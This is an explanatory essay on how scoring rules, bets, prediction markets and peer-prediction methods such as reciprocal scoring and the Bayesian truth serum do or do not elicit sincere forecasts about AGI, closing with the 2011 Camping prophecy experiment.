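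The second forecaster is far ahead, but this is weak evidence that he is right. Even if the true risk had been 10% a year, he would have had a 73% chance of leading after three years. The log score better reflects the strength of the evidence. He gave three years without AGI a 97% chance and his opponent gave them 73%, which should raise an undecided observer's confidence in him from 50% to 57%. If AGI then arrived in 2027, the first forecaster would have given that year a 6.6% chance and the second just under 1%, and the same observer should then be 87% confident in the first. People with long timelines can therefore expect to lead on points for years, whether or not their timelines are accurate.

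The judge also has to fix the cut-off date in advance. If a critic waits until short timelines look bad and then adds up the scores, forecasters could not have prepared for that rule by reporting their honest beliefs.

Forecasts about nearer events settle sooner. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger gives a different impression, because only one of its five settled forecasts, the Olympiad gold, had come true by September 2026. But the site selects the loudest predictions and grades them as hits or misses. Someone who announces five events that he thinks are each 20% likely should expect one hit,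 so without stated probabilities a list of misses cannot show that anyone was overconfident.

### How Metaculus scores its AGI question

In *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users to forecast the date of AGI. The question opened on 23 August 2020 and will close on 24 December 2199. Each forecaster submits a probability distribution over dates. According to Metaculus, in early 2025 the middle half of the crowd's probability lay between October 2026 and April 2038, with 1.7% after the closing date. The median was April 2030. It later moved to October 2033, and by November 2026 it had returned to 15 April 2030, with about 1,900 people taking part.

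Metaculus considered scores that reward near misses but chose the log score for dates. It rescales the score so that a flat distribution over the whole range scores zero and the best possible forecast scores 183. The site adds a thin uniform layer to everyone's distribution, so a forecaster who assigns no probability to the correct date scores about −230 instead of minus infinity. If AGI has not arrived by the closing date, the site will treat the question as a yes-or-no forecast and score the probability that each person placed after that date.

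A forecaster can change her distribution at any time, and her final score is an average over the question's full scheduled period, weighted by how long each forecast stood. If AGI arrives early, the remaining time until 2199 counts as zero, because the score would not be proper otherwise.

To see why, suppose a question asks whether AGI will arrive within ten years. A forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that it will arrive at the end of the first year, and that otherwise it won't arrive at all. If the site averaged scores only over the time the question was open, her first-year forecast would make up her entire score if AGI arrived and a tenth of it if AGI did not. Multiplying these shares by her probabilities gives a weight of 0.1 × 1, or 0.10, for yes and 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, for no. Her best report would be 0.10/0.19, or 53%, although she believes 10%. If the site instead counted the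 nine years after an early close as zeros, her first-year forecast would make up a tenth of her score either way, and her best report would be 10%.

This correction makes the incentive very weak. If AGI arrived on 15 April 2030, the question would have run for 5.4% of its scheduled life, so a forecaster who had made the best possible prediction from the first day would get about 10 points out of 183. Metaculus also calculates a "spot" score from forecasts at a single moment. For this question, that moment was 25 August 2020, two days after it opened, so the score leaves out everyone who joined later. Nobody gets either score until AGI arrives or the question closes in 2199.

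The site's peer score compares each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. It is also proper, because a forecaster can't change the others' scores by misreporting. However, the crowd's median usually beats most of its members, so a forecaster can do well by copying it. The copied number is sincere if she trusts the crowd more than herself, but an observer can't learn from it what she would have concluded alone.

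### Risk aversion and the binarized rule

The proof that honest reporting is best assumes that the forecaster wants the highest average score. If the points are dollars and she dislikes risk, she may do better by reporting a probability closer to 50% than she believes, because this makes her payments in the two outcomes more equal.

Suppose an experimenter pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier loss, and a forecaster with a 10% credence values money by its square root. If she reports 10%, she gets $19 if the event happens and $99 if it does not. She does best by reporting about 17%, which gives her about $31 if the event happens and $97 if it does not. An observer who took that report at face value would overestimate her credence. The effect is much smaller if the payment is small compared with her savings. Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, show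 that for two standard types of risk aversion, an observer can recover the true belief from the distorted report.

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, proposed a way to avoid the distortion. The forecaster reports q, and the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1. She wins a fixed prize if her Brier loss is below that number, so her chance of winning is 1 minus her loss. Because the prize is fixed, she can't trade a smaller prize for a safer one, and if she prefers winning, she should minimize her expected loss. By the proof above, she does that by reporting her credence. With a 10% credence, an honest report gives her a 91% chance of the prize, and a report of 17% gives her 90.5%.

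In Hossain and Okui's own experiment, subjects reported probabilities more accurately under the binarized scoring rule than under the ordinary Brier payment.

The binarized rule does not help if the forecaster has another stake in the event, as Hossain and Okui acknowledge. If she expects money to be worth less to her after AGI, her best report understates her probability of AGI by exactly as much as the price she would pay for a ticket does.

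### When explaining the incentives makes reports worse

The half-point difference between 91% and 90.5% suggests another weakness, which *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) showed in a laboratory experiment at the University of Pittsburgh. The experimenters told students the chance that a red urn had been chosen instead of a blue one, for example 80%, then asked them to report it. The students could win $8 under the binarized rule. Since they had all been given the right answer, any other report was false.

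All the students were told that truthful reporting gave them the best chance of winning. One group of about 60 also saw exactly how each report would change their chances of winning. That group made false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a group that didn't see those figures. When the true chance was something other than 50%, the rates were 52.8% with the figures and 20.3% without them. Most of the extra false reports were between the true chance and 50%.

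The figures themselves made it look attractive to misreport. A student who knew that red had an 80% chance and reported 80% would win the prize 96% of the time if the urn was red and 36% of the time if it was blue. If she reported 70% instead, she would win 91% of the time if it was red and 51% if it was blue. This reduces her overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, but it looks like a good trade because she gains more if the urn is blue than she loses if it is red. Some students wrote that they had stuck to 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

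Danz and colleagues tested several explanations. Confusion about the task cannot account for the difference, since students without the figures did much better. Measured risk aversion did not predict who made false reports. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced the rate of false reports to 32.5%. Another group began without the figures and learned its chances of winning only after each round. Its rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. When other students chose among the pairs of lotteries that underlie the rule, with no mention of beliefs, most failed to choose the best one.

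The problem also affects beliefs with no known right answer. In a second experiment, students estimated how likely they were to win a tournament in adding numbers. Women's estimates were 15 percentage points lower than those of men who performed as well when students did not have the payment figures, but the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant when they did. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data, without new subjects, and confirmed the bias towards the centre. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) concluded in their review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports.

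The same bias would make disagreements about AGI look smaller than they are. Danz and colleagues estimated that reports of 20% and 80% moved on average 29% of the way to 50%. Two forecasters with those credences would report about 29% and 71%, shrinking the gap between them from 60 points to about 43. The students had no audience to impress, so their false reports were not posturing. If a forecaster's paid report is milder than his public one, an observer should therefore hesitate to call him insincere. A sensible organiser would tell forecasters that honesty gives them the best chance of winning and provide the scoring formula only to those who want it.

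### Prizes for first place

Forecasting contests often calculate scores with a proper rule and then give the prize to whoever scores best, which can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose ten people all think AI has a 30% chance of reaching some milestone, and only the best forecaster wins. If all ten report 30%, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning. But if one of them reports 29%, she wins outright whenever the milestone is not reached, which is 70% of the time. The others have the same incentive, so reports fall towards zero. Once nine people say 0%, the tenth can win 30% of the time by saying 100%, while each of the nine has about an 8% chance.

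The decision theorists Casey Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in 2007 that people who care about beating other forecasters have a reason to report probabilities more extreme than those they believe. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* warns of the same problem in contests on the Good Judgment Open website that cover only a few questions.

Metaculus divides its tournament prizes among many forecasters in proportion to the square of their total peer scores, and gives nothing to those with negative totals. Squaring the scores rewards risk-taking. For example, a forecaster who is sure of 10 points earns a share proportional to 100, while one with equal chances of 20 and −5 averages 7.5 points but earns an average share proportional to 200. Metaculus therefore calls the scheme "essentially proper" only for tournaments with enough independent questions, where luck mostly cancels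 out. Questions about AI are seldom independent, since a general speed-up or slowdown would affect most of them at once. Metaculus typically changes the weights of highly correlated questions, which reduces the problem.

Jens Witkowski and colleagues designed a contest that restores the incentive to be honest. For each question, the organiser awards one point by a lottery in which forecasters with better scores have a higher chance of winning. The forecaster with the most points wins the contest. Forecasters then gain nothing by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe, provided that they regard the questions as independent. But luck strongly affects who wins unless there are many questions, and there is only one question about when AGI arrives.

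Forecasters can also improve their records by choosing which questions to answer. *Scoring Rules*, an overview of such methods, points out that ranking people by their trading profits discourages them from answering long-term questions. A forecaster's low average loss on questions about next month doesn't justify trusting their forecasts about 2040.

### Reputation and other outside rewards

A forecaster who wants to look well informed may have reason to misreport even if his audience will eventually check the outcome. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed this problem in 2006. Suppose the shared estimate for AGI is 2030, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2040, and he gives the two equal weight. His honest forecast is 2035. If his listeners know how he reasons and believe he is honest, they will infer from "2035" that his evidence pointed to 2040. But he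 expects AGI in 2035, so he would look best informed if they thought his evidence had pointed there. He forecasts mid-2032 to give that impression.

Listeners who expect this will stop taking his dates literally and will then learn less from his forecasts. When forecasters compete for attention, they have an incentive to differ from the consensus instead. If everyone else says 2030, he would share the credit for a correct forecast of 2030 but get all the credit for a correct forecast of 2040. Concern for reputation can therefore move a forecast towards the consensus or away from it, and an observer who doesn't know which kind of reward matters to the forecaster can't correct for it.

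A scoring rule that is proper in points or dollars is proper only for someone who cares about nothing else. Suppose a commentator earns $50 in fees for every percentage point he adds to his public probability of AGI, but must pay $25,000 times his Brier loss. The first point of exaggeration raises his expected penalty by only $2.50. He does best by exaggerating by 10 points, beyond which further exaggeration adds more to his expected penalty than to his fees. Those 10 points earn him $500 in fees and add $250 to his expected penalty. If the multiplier were $1,000, a commentator who believed 10% would do best by announcing 100%.

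A bet at the announced odds deters small exaggerations more strongly than the scoring rule does, because its expected cost rises in direct proportion to the exaggeration. If a critic always took the other side, a pot of just over $5,000 would make even the first percentage point of exaggeration unprofitable for this commentator. The scoring rule elicits a more exact number from someone with nothing else to gain, but it does little to deter small exaggerations from anyone else. Larger payments under the rule reduce the incentive to exaggerate, but some exaggeration remains profitable at any multiplier.

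Delay weakens the rule further. The commentator collects his fees now but pays the penalty only when the question is settled. If that takes ten years and he can earn 5% a year on his money, the $25,000 multiplier is worth about $15,300 today, and his most profitable exaggeration grows from 10 points to 16.

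## Paying forecasters before the outcome is known

A reward that is decades away gives people little reason to be honest now. If money earns 5% a year, a promise of $100 in 2100 is worth less than $3 today. Some forecasts will never earn a reward because nobody can check them, such as a forecast of what AI would have done under a law that never passed.

Researchers and bettors have therefore looked for ways to pay sooner. Four of their proposals base the payment on an opinion about the outcome instead of the outcome itself. Depending on the proposal, that opinion comes from the two bettors, another group of forecasters, a whole survey panel or the last person to make a forecast. The payment then rewards honesty only if that opinion is honest too.

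### What a long bet costs

Money staked on a bet usually earns nothing until the bet ends. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets*, gives the example of a trader who can pay 50 cents for a ticket that she thinks has a 60% chance of paying $1. Her expected gain of 20% is excellent if the market settles tomorrow, but over five years a bond paying 4% would earn almost 22% at much less risk.

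The Long Now Foundation, which hosts the bet between Kapor and Kurzweil, reduces this problem by investing the stakes. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* works through an example under the foundation's rules. Two people stake $1,000 each for ten years, and the winner's charity gets both stakes plus half of the investment income. If the stock market returns 7% a year, the charity gets about $2,967. Either bettor could instead put $1,000 in an index fund and give the charity $1,967 for certain. So the bet is better only for someone who thinks her chance of winning is above 66% (1,967/2,967).

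Her opponent must be equally confident of the opposite outcome. Someone who gives AGI by 2036 a 60% chance and someone who gives it 40% would both do better with the fund, so their failure to bet doesn't show whether they are sincere. A ten-year bet makes sense only for people whose probabilities differ by at least 33 percentage points. Over 27 years, the length of Kapor and Kurzweil's bet, each side would need to be 86% confident. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, which also uses a stock index as its benchmark, calls the foundation's site a poorly structured market and not a good way to raise money for charity.

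Delay also pushes market prices towards 50%, as the economist Werner Antweiler showed in 2012. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if AGI exists by 2036 costs 10 cents. Someone who thinks that is impossible can stake 90 cents to win 10, a return of only about 1% a year. Someone who thinks AGI has a 20% chance can stake 10 cents and expect to double it, a return of about 7% a year. The believer has a better reason to trade than the doubter, so the price can stay too high for years. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found the same pattern in 1,787 real markets, where prices were fairly well calibrated shortly before the markets closed but significantly biased long before.

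Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, now pay interest on open positions. To test the effect, Maresca ran simulated markets with AI language models as traders. The traders had the same information whether their market lasted four days or two years. The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, compared with the roughly 6 points that Antweiler's model implies. Paying interest raised the share of wealth that traders put into the two-year market from 17% to 62%, close to the 75% in the four-day market, and eliminated about 83% of the loss in accuracy. Human traders may behave less rationally than these models. The exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, so someone who buys $500 of AGI contracts and sees their price halve earns interest on only $250.

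### Settling every two years

Interest makes waiting cheaper, but the bettors still have to wait. Barnett and Besiroglu offered a way round this in 2022, when they gave opponents of their bet on seven AI achievements the option of repeated two-year contracts. Besiroglu (2022), in *Tamay's Shortform*, had described the procedure, using five-year contracts as the example:

1. Two people bet on a distant event at agreed odds.
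2. When the contract ends, each sends a current probability to a trusted intermediary, who announces both at once.
3. Either bettor can then end the bet, and they settle at the average of the two new probabilities.
4. Each must also accept new bets from the other at the probability she has just reported.

Suppose Alice backs AGI by 2040 and Bob bets against it, with $100 in the pot and an implied probability of 40%. Two years later Alice reports 60% and Bob reports 30%. The average is 45%, so Alice's side of the bet is now worth $45 instead of $40, and Bob pays her $5.

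Alice could have earned $20 by reporting 90%, because the average would then have been 60%. The fourth step deters her, because Bob could make her stake $90 against his $10 in a new bet on AGI. By her own estimate of 60%, she would expect to lose $30 on that bet, which is more than the extra $15 she would earn by lying. Each point of exaggeration moves the settlement by only half a point, so lying is unprofitable if the new bet is more than half the size of the old one. Besiroglu asked only that the new bet be a "non-trivial fraction", which may be too small. One reader compared the rule to economist Glen Weyl's idea of letting owners set the taxable value of their property but making them sell to anyone who offers that price.

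One bettor can owe the other money even when neither has changed their mind. If Alice's credence is 90% and Bob's is 35%, and they bet at 40%, their average credence after two years without any news will still be 62.5%. Bob will owe Alice $22.50 because the original odds were much closer to his credence than to hers. A reader named MichaelStJules made this objection and concluded that observers would learn little from the payments about where opinion was heading. Publishing both credences on the day of the bet would solve that problem, since observers could then see whether they had changed.

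Another reader, Dagon, doubted that opponents would move closer to the truth on a claim that nobody can test in the meantime, and preferred bets on nearer events. MichaelStJules suggested betting on how the odds in a large market or on Metaculus would change. The result of such a bet would depend heavily on when it settled. Metaculus's median for AGI moved from 2030 to 2033 and back, so someone who bet in early 2025 that it would move to a later year could have won or broken even.

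### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters without a bet. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records and dividing them into independent teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets.

Suppose a forecaster is paid $100 minus the square of the difference, in percentage points, between her forecast and the other team's median, and never less than zero. She thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2040. She knows little about the people on the other team except that they are careful, so her best guess is that they will reach the same conclusion, and she says 30%. If their median turns out to be 35%, she gets $75. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point (an answer people choose because they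 expect others to choose it), provided that they all expect each other to aim for accuracy.

Other answers can also become Schelling points. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie must predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by switching answers alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the modelling, and that everyone who does it will reach 500 million, only that answer can win the prize.

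One honest forecaster is enough in this example because the prize requires unanimity. Karger and colleagues recommend a method that instead uses the other team's median, which one person can't shift. If seven members of a team of twelve say 50%, the median is 50% whatever the other five say.

The method also discourages people from using what only they know. A researcher who has seen an unreleased AI system and now gives AGI by 2030 a 60% chance should still report 20% if she expects the other team to say 20%. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. A large team might find an article in an obscure language this way, but not results that an AI company keeps secret.

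Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. They forecast ten quantities, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group competed for $100 prizes under the Brier score. Another, the reciprocal group, competed for the same prizes by predicting the answers of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a random draw. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, covering the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, the Brier group did slightly better than the reciprocal group.

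So when people expect the reference panel to be accurate, reciprocal scoring can motivate them about as well as an ordinary scoring rule. The experiment is weaker evidence about AGI forecasts, because every question had an answer within four weeks and few people have a public reputation that depends on their views about the price of oil.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argued for using reciprocal scoring on catastrophes, where feedback on accuracy comes slowly or not at all. The Forecasting Research Institute used it that year in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They gave their own probabilities and also predicted the median answers of the superforecasters and the experts. The organisers could score those predictions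 within months instead of waiting until 2100.

According to the institute's 2023 report, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to narrow the gap. The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters put the chance at about one in five by 2050 and three in four by 2100.

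Asking forecasters for their own forecast as well as a prediction of their group's answer has an advantage over reciprocal scoring alone, because a superforecaster who privately agreed with the AI experts could give 3% as her own forecast and predict 0.4% for her group without losing money. But she would not have earned anything for the honest 3%, so the eightfold gap between the groups is evidence of a real disagreement only to the extent that people answer truthfully when they have no particular reason not to.

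The tournament also shows the danger of using skilled forecasters as a reference on AI. The institute later found that the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Anyone paid to match the superforecasters would have had a strong incentive to give this outcome a similarly low probability.

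### How a newer panel pays its experts

The institute also runs the expert panel LEAP, which relies on more ordinary payments. Experts get $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys, or $166.67 a survey, whatever they forecast (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey. The panel also offers rewards based on proper scoring rules for what Murphy and colleagues call "timely forecasting questions".

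A flat fee gives people no reason to lie, but it doesn't deter anyone who already has one. The additional rewards can help with forecasts about distant dates if the event happens early. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while a quarter of the experts gave less than 30%. When AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, those forecasts could be scored fourteen years early. If none of the problems had been solved that way, the sceptics would have had to wait until 2040 to get credit.

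For one question, LEAP used the panel's own future opinion as the outcome. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each one best matched actual progress. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. The report originally presented this as the probability of rapid progress.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the two figures can differ. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. One superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question, and others probably did too. The institute corrected the report's wording.

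Ezra Karger, the economist who helped to design both LEAP and reciprocal scoring, defended the question by imagining a panelist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. He argued that asking Bob what his peers will say produces a useful answer that the institute can score. titotal replied that a single question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may be unsure about AI, or may think that the panelists choose at random. titotal proposed asking panelists for their own probability and adding a second question that the institute can score. The first answer would show what people say they believe, though again only the second would earn a reward.

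### Answers more common than people predicted

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, pays people for their own answers. Each person answers a question and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. The predicted share is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. If 40% of a panel say they expect AGI by 2035, and the panel predicted 25%, each "yes" earns log₂(40/25), or 0.68 points. Each "no" loses 0.32 points, because 60% gave that answer and the panel predicted 75%.

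Honest answers earn more because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose everyone knows that the share of AI researchers who privately expect AGI by 2035 is either 70% or 30%, and considers the two equally likely. A researcher who expects it herself should give the higher figure a 70% chance. She therefore predicts that 58% of her colleagues expect AGI by 2035, while a researcher who doesn't expect it predicts 42%.

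If the true share of "yes" answers is 70%, the average prediction is only about 53%, so "yes" earns 0.41 points and "no" loses 0.63. If the true share is 30%, the scores are reversed. A researcher who privately expects AGI thinks there is a 70% chance that the true share is 70%, so she expects to gain 0.10 points by answering "yes" and lose 0.31 by answering "no". The full method also rewards accurate predictions of the shares, to encourage people to make them carefully.

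Unlike reciprocal scoring, the truth serum is designed for people who hold minority opinions. A researcher who expects only 30% of the panel to agree with her can still profit from saying what she thinks, as long as the others expect even fewer people to agree with her. The method doesn't test whether her opinion is correct. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which it made answers to online surveys more honest.

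### Markets that settle on their last forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay forecasters even if the outcome is never known. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed probability of closing. The final forecast then stands in for the outcome, and the earlier forecasters earn money according to how much they moved the market towards it.

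If the previous forecast was q′, the new one is q and the final one is r, the payment in bits is

r log₂(q/q′) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − q′))

Suppose a bit is worth $100, and a forecaster raises the market's probability of AGI by 2040 from 20% to 40%. She earns $29 if the final forecast is 50% and loses $13 if it is 20%.

A forecaster whose payment depends on the last forecast might be tempted to exaggerate to influence it. The market therefore pays her a score only if enough people forecast after her, each with new evidence, to outweigh her influence. The last few forecasters get a flat fee because too few people follow them. If the organiser wants about 40 people to earn scored payments and 10 to get the fee, the market should have a 2% chance of closing after each forecast, which gives an average of 50 participants.

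Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is each forecaster's best strategy if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, do not mind risk and would agree if they had the same evidence. Each forecaster's evidence must also be independent of the others' given the true answer, and must be informative but not overwhelming. These assumptions fit AGI badly. Kokotajlo and Erdil know much of the same evidence and still disagree. Ten later forecasters who have all read the same benchmark results are also less able to correct an exaggeration than ten who each know something different.

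*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical. It calls a market that settles on its own price a bubble with no fundamental value, and sees no reason to expect it to work. It also rejects, as evidence for the method, a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organisers settled that market on its final prices because the replications took too long, but the traders had expected an ordinary settlement when they made their forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call experiments the most important next step, and describe the results for related methods as limited and mixed.

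### When everyone repeats the public line

Forecasters may all give the same insincere forecast. Suppose every member of a panel privately gives AGI by 2040 a 20% chance but says 50% in public, and each expects the others to keep saying 50%. The table shows what one member earns by repeating the 50% forecast or by being the only one to depart from it, using the prizes from the earlier examples. In the two-year contract, he has bet $50 against AGI at even odds, and his opponent is also on the panel.

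| Method | Says 50% | Says 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year contract | $0 | gains $15 |
| Reciprocal scoring | gains $100 | $0 |
| Self-resolving market, already at 50% | $0 | loses $32 |

The two-year contract rewards honesty because whatever one bettor loses by continuing to feign a belief goes to the other. However, two people who privately agree would have no reason to bet, except for show.

Reciprocal scoring does worst, since it pays the full prize for conformity. Larger prizes strengthen the incentive to conform. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of her own estimate and the forecast she expects from others. With equal weights, the member of this panel reports 35%. If the prize counts three times as much as the truth, she reports 42.5%. Karger and colleagues would avoid the problem by choosing forecasters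 with records of accuracy, whom others can trust to be unbiased. But a good record on elections is weak evidence that someone will resist conforming to a public position on AI.

In the self-resolving market, people who repeat the current forecast earn nothing, so a group would earn more if all its members were honest. This gives no incentive to a member who expects to be the only honest one. The first person to move the market to the public line even makes a profit. If the market opened at 20% and the public line is 50%, she earns $32 for moving it there.

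The truth serum is better for dissenters, but only if there are several of them. Suppose 100 panelists must say whether AGI is at least 50% likely by 2040, and they predict that 1% will say no. A single dissenter matches that prediction and earns nothing, slightly less than he would earn by conforming. If ten people dissent, each earns log₂(10/1), or 3.3 points, and those who conformed lose a little. A private poll before the survey might show potential dissenters that others agreed with them, but if everyone saw the results, they would predict the dissent, which would eliminate the bonus.

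All three methods without a bet therefore need forecasters to believe that most others will be honest. That assumption is reasonable for a survey about oil prices, but it largely presupposes the answer when the aim is to find out whether people who talk about AGI are posturing. Anonymity would help, since members would no longer earn fees or approval by saying 50%, but they might still say 50% because they expect everyone else to.

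Srinivasan and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard: putting trusted people at the end of the market. If the forecasters know that the last participant will honestly say 20%, the first forecaster to lower the market from 50% to 20% earns $28 instead of losing $32. Reciprocal scoring could use a trusted panel in the same way. The organiser would need to find people who understand AI well and have nothing to gain from what they say about it.

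### AI forecasters as a reference

AI systems may fill that role. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. AI forecasters are much cheaper than a team of superforecasters, and they have no job or speaking fees to protect. An organiser can also check an AI forecaster's record on thousands of settled questions before relying on it for an open one.

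An AI forecast would not be fully independent, though. AI models learn from text that includes prominent people's public statements about AI, and some come from companies that profit from excitement about it. Ten forecasting systems built on the same model may also share its errors, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate experts. An organiser could test the influence of the public statements by asking for a forecast with and without access to them. If the forecast moved from 20% to 45% when the model was given those statements, it would be a poor check on them.

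Accuracy is a more immediate problem. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of the year, and AI solved one in November. One miss could be bad luck, and some experts deny there is a general problem, but most of the misses have been in the same direction. Under the reciprocal prize used above, someone who sincerely gave that event a 40% chance would have earned $100 for saying 5% and nothing for saying 40%.

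AI forecasters are also weaker on conditional questions, such as how likely a milestone is if AGI arrives by 2030. An observer must answer questions like this to interpret a milestone bet. The Forecasting Research Institute found that models from about a year earlier did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

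If participants can consult the same AI forecaster, reciprocal scoring will pay them to copy its answer. The organiser would have to keep the reference system private, and even then participants could use a similar system to estimate its answer. An AI forecaster would be more useful for settling two-year contracts. If Alice and Bob bet at 40% and settled at an AI forecaster's probability of 30%, Alice would owe Bob $10, and neither could change that by misreporting a credence. But they would be betting on the AI forecaster's probability in two years, not on AGI itself. If Alice expected it to keep underestimating AI progress until then, she would have good reason to refuse the contract, even if she sincerely expected AGI by 2040.

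## Experiments on whether payment reveals sincere belief

The payment schemes described so far rest on the idea that people are more honest about their beliefs when money depends on what they say. Economists and political scientists have tested this, but their main experiments concern a religious prophecy, American party politics and inflation, not AGI. How far the results apply to AGI forecasters depends on how similar the beliefs, audiences and payments are.

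### The end of the world on 21 May 2011

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, taught that God would judge the world on 21 May 2011. He said the saved would rise to heaven that day and everyone else would endure five months of chaos until 21 October, when God would destroy all creation. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in over 40 countries.

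Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, used the prophecy to measure religious belief. On 8 and 15 May they set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda and asked people leaving to take a survey. On 14 May they did the same at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but believe nobody can know the date. The Adventists in the study gave Judgment Day, on average, about a 40% chance of coming in their lifetimes, and very few expected it on 21 May.

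Participants chose between $5 at once and a larger amount four weeks later, after the predicted date. To find the amount at which each person would switch, the researchers used a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had published in 1964:

1. The participant saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500. She circled every amount that she would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. If she preferred the $5 to all of them, she circled a box that said so.
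2. A researcher flipped a coin to decide whether her choice would count. Some participants needed one head, a 50% chance. Others needed four heads in a row, a 6% chance.
3. If the choice counted, the researcher drew a ball. If she had circled its amount, she got a cheque for that amount that she could cash in four weeks. If not, she got a cheque for $5 that she could cash at once.

As with the randomly priced tickets described earlier, people gain nothing by giving a false answer. Suppose a woman would wait four weeks for $20 or more rather than take $5 at once. If she circles only amounts above $100 and the ball shows $50, she gets the $5, though she would rather have waited for the $50. If she circles everything from $10 up and the ball shows $10, she has to wait four weeks for $10, though she would rather have had the $5 at once.

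The researchers took no names and tried to stop participants from talking to each other. They excluded a mother and daughter who discussed the choice and two people who turned out to be observers, which left 23 followers of Camping and 29 Adventists.

One follower asked for $200, and the rest turned down every amount below $500. The Adventists asked for a median of $7 and an average of about $20.

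Someone who circled every amount above $5 could expect an average of $79 if the choice counted, $74 more than someone who insisted on the $5. Pretending to believe would therefore have cost an unbeliever an average of $37 in the group with a 50% chance of payment, and less than $5 in the group with a 6% chance. Fellow believers would not see the choice, so followers could not use it to impress them. Followers in the two groups made much the same choices, although 23 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Augenblick and colleagues concluded that the followers sincerely held their belief, which turned out to be false.

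### Worthless money as a measuring instrument

A ticket that pays out only if the world ends is useless to its holder, so its price doesn't show how likely she thinks the end is. The 2011 experiment avoided this problem by offering money payable after the predicted date, which would be useful only if the world did not end. The more confident a follower was in the prophecy, the more of this money he would require in place of $5 today.

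Suppose that the followers were otherwise as patient as the median Adventist, who considered $7 in four weeks about as good as $5 today. A follower who gives the prophecy a probability D will then ask for

X = 7 / (1 − D)

dollars. At a credence of 50% he asks for $14, at 90% for $70, and at 98.6% for $500. A follower who turned down everything below $500 was therefore about 98.6% sure or more. Risk aversion would make the true figure higher still.

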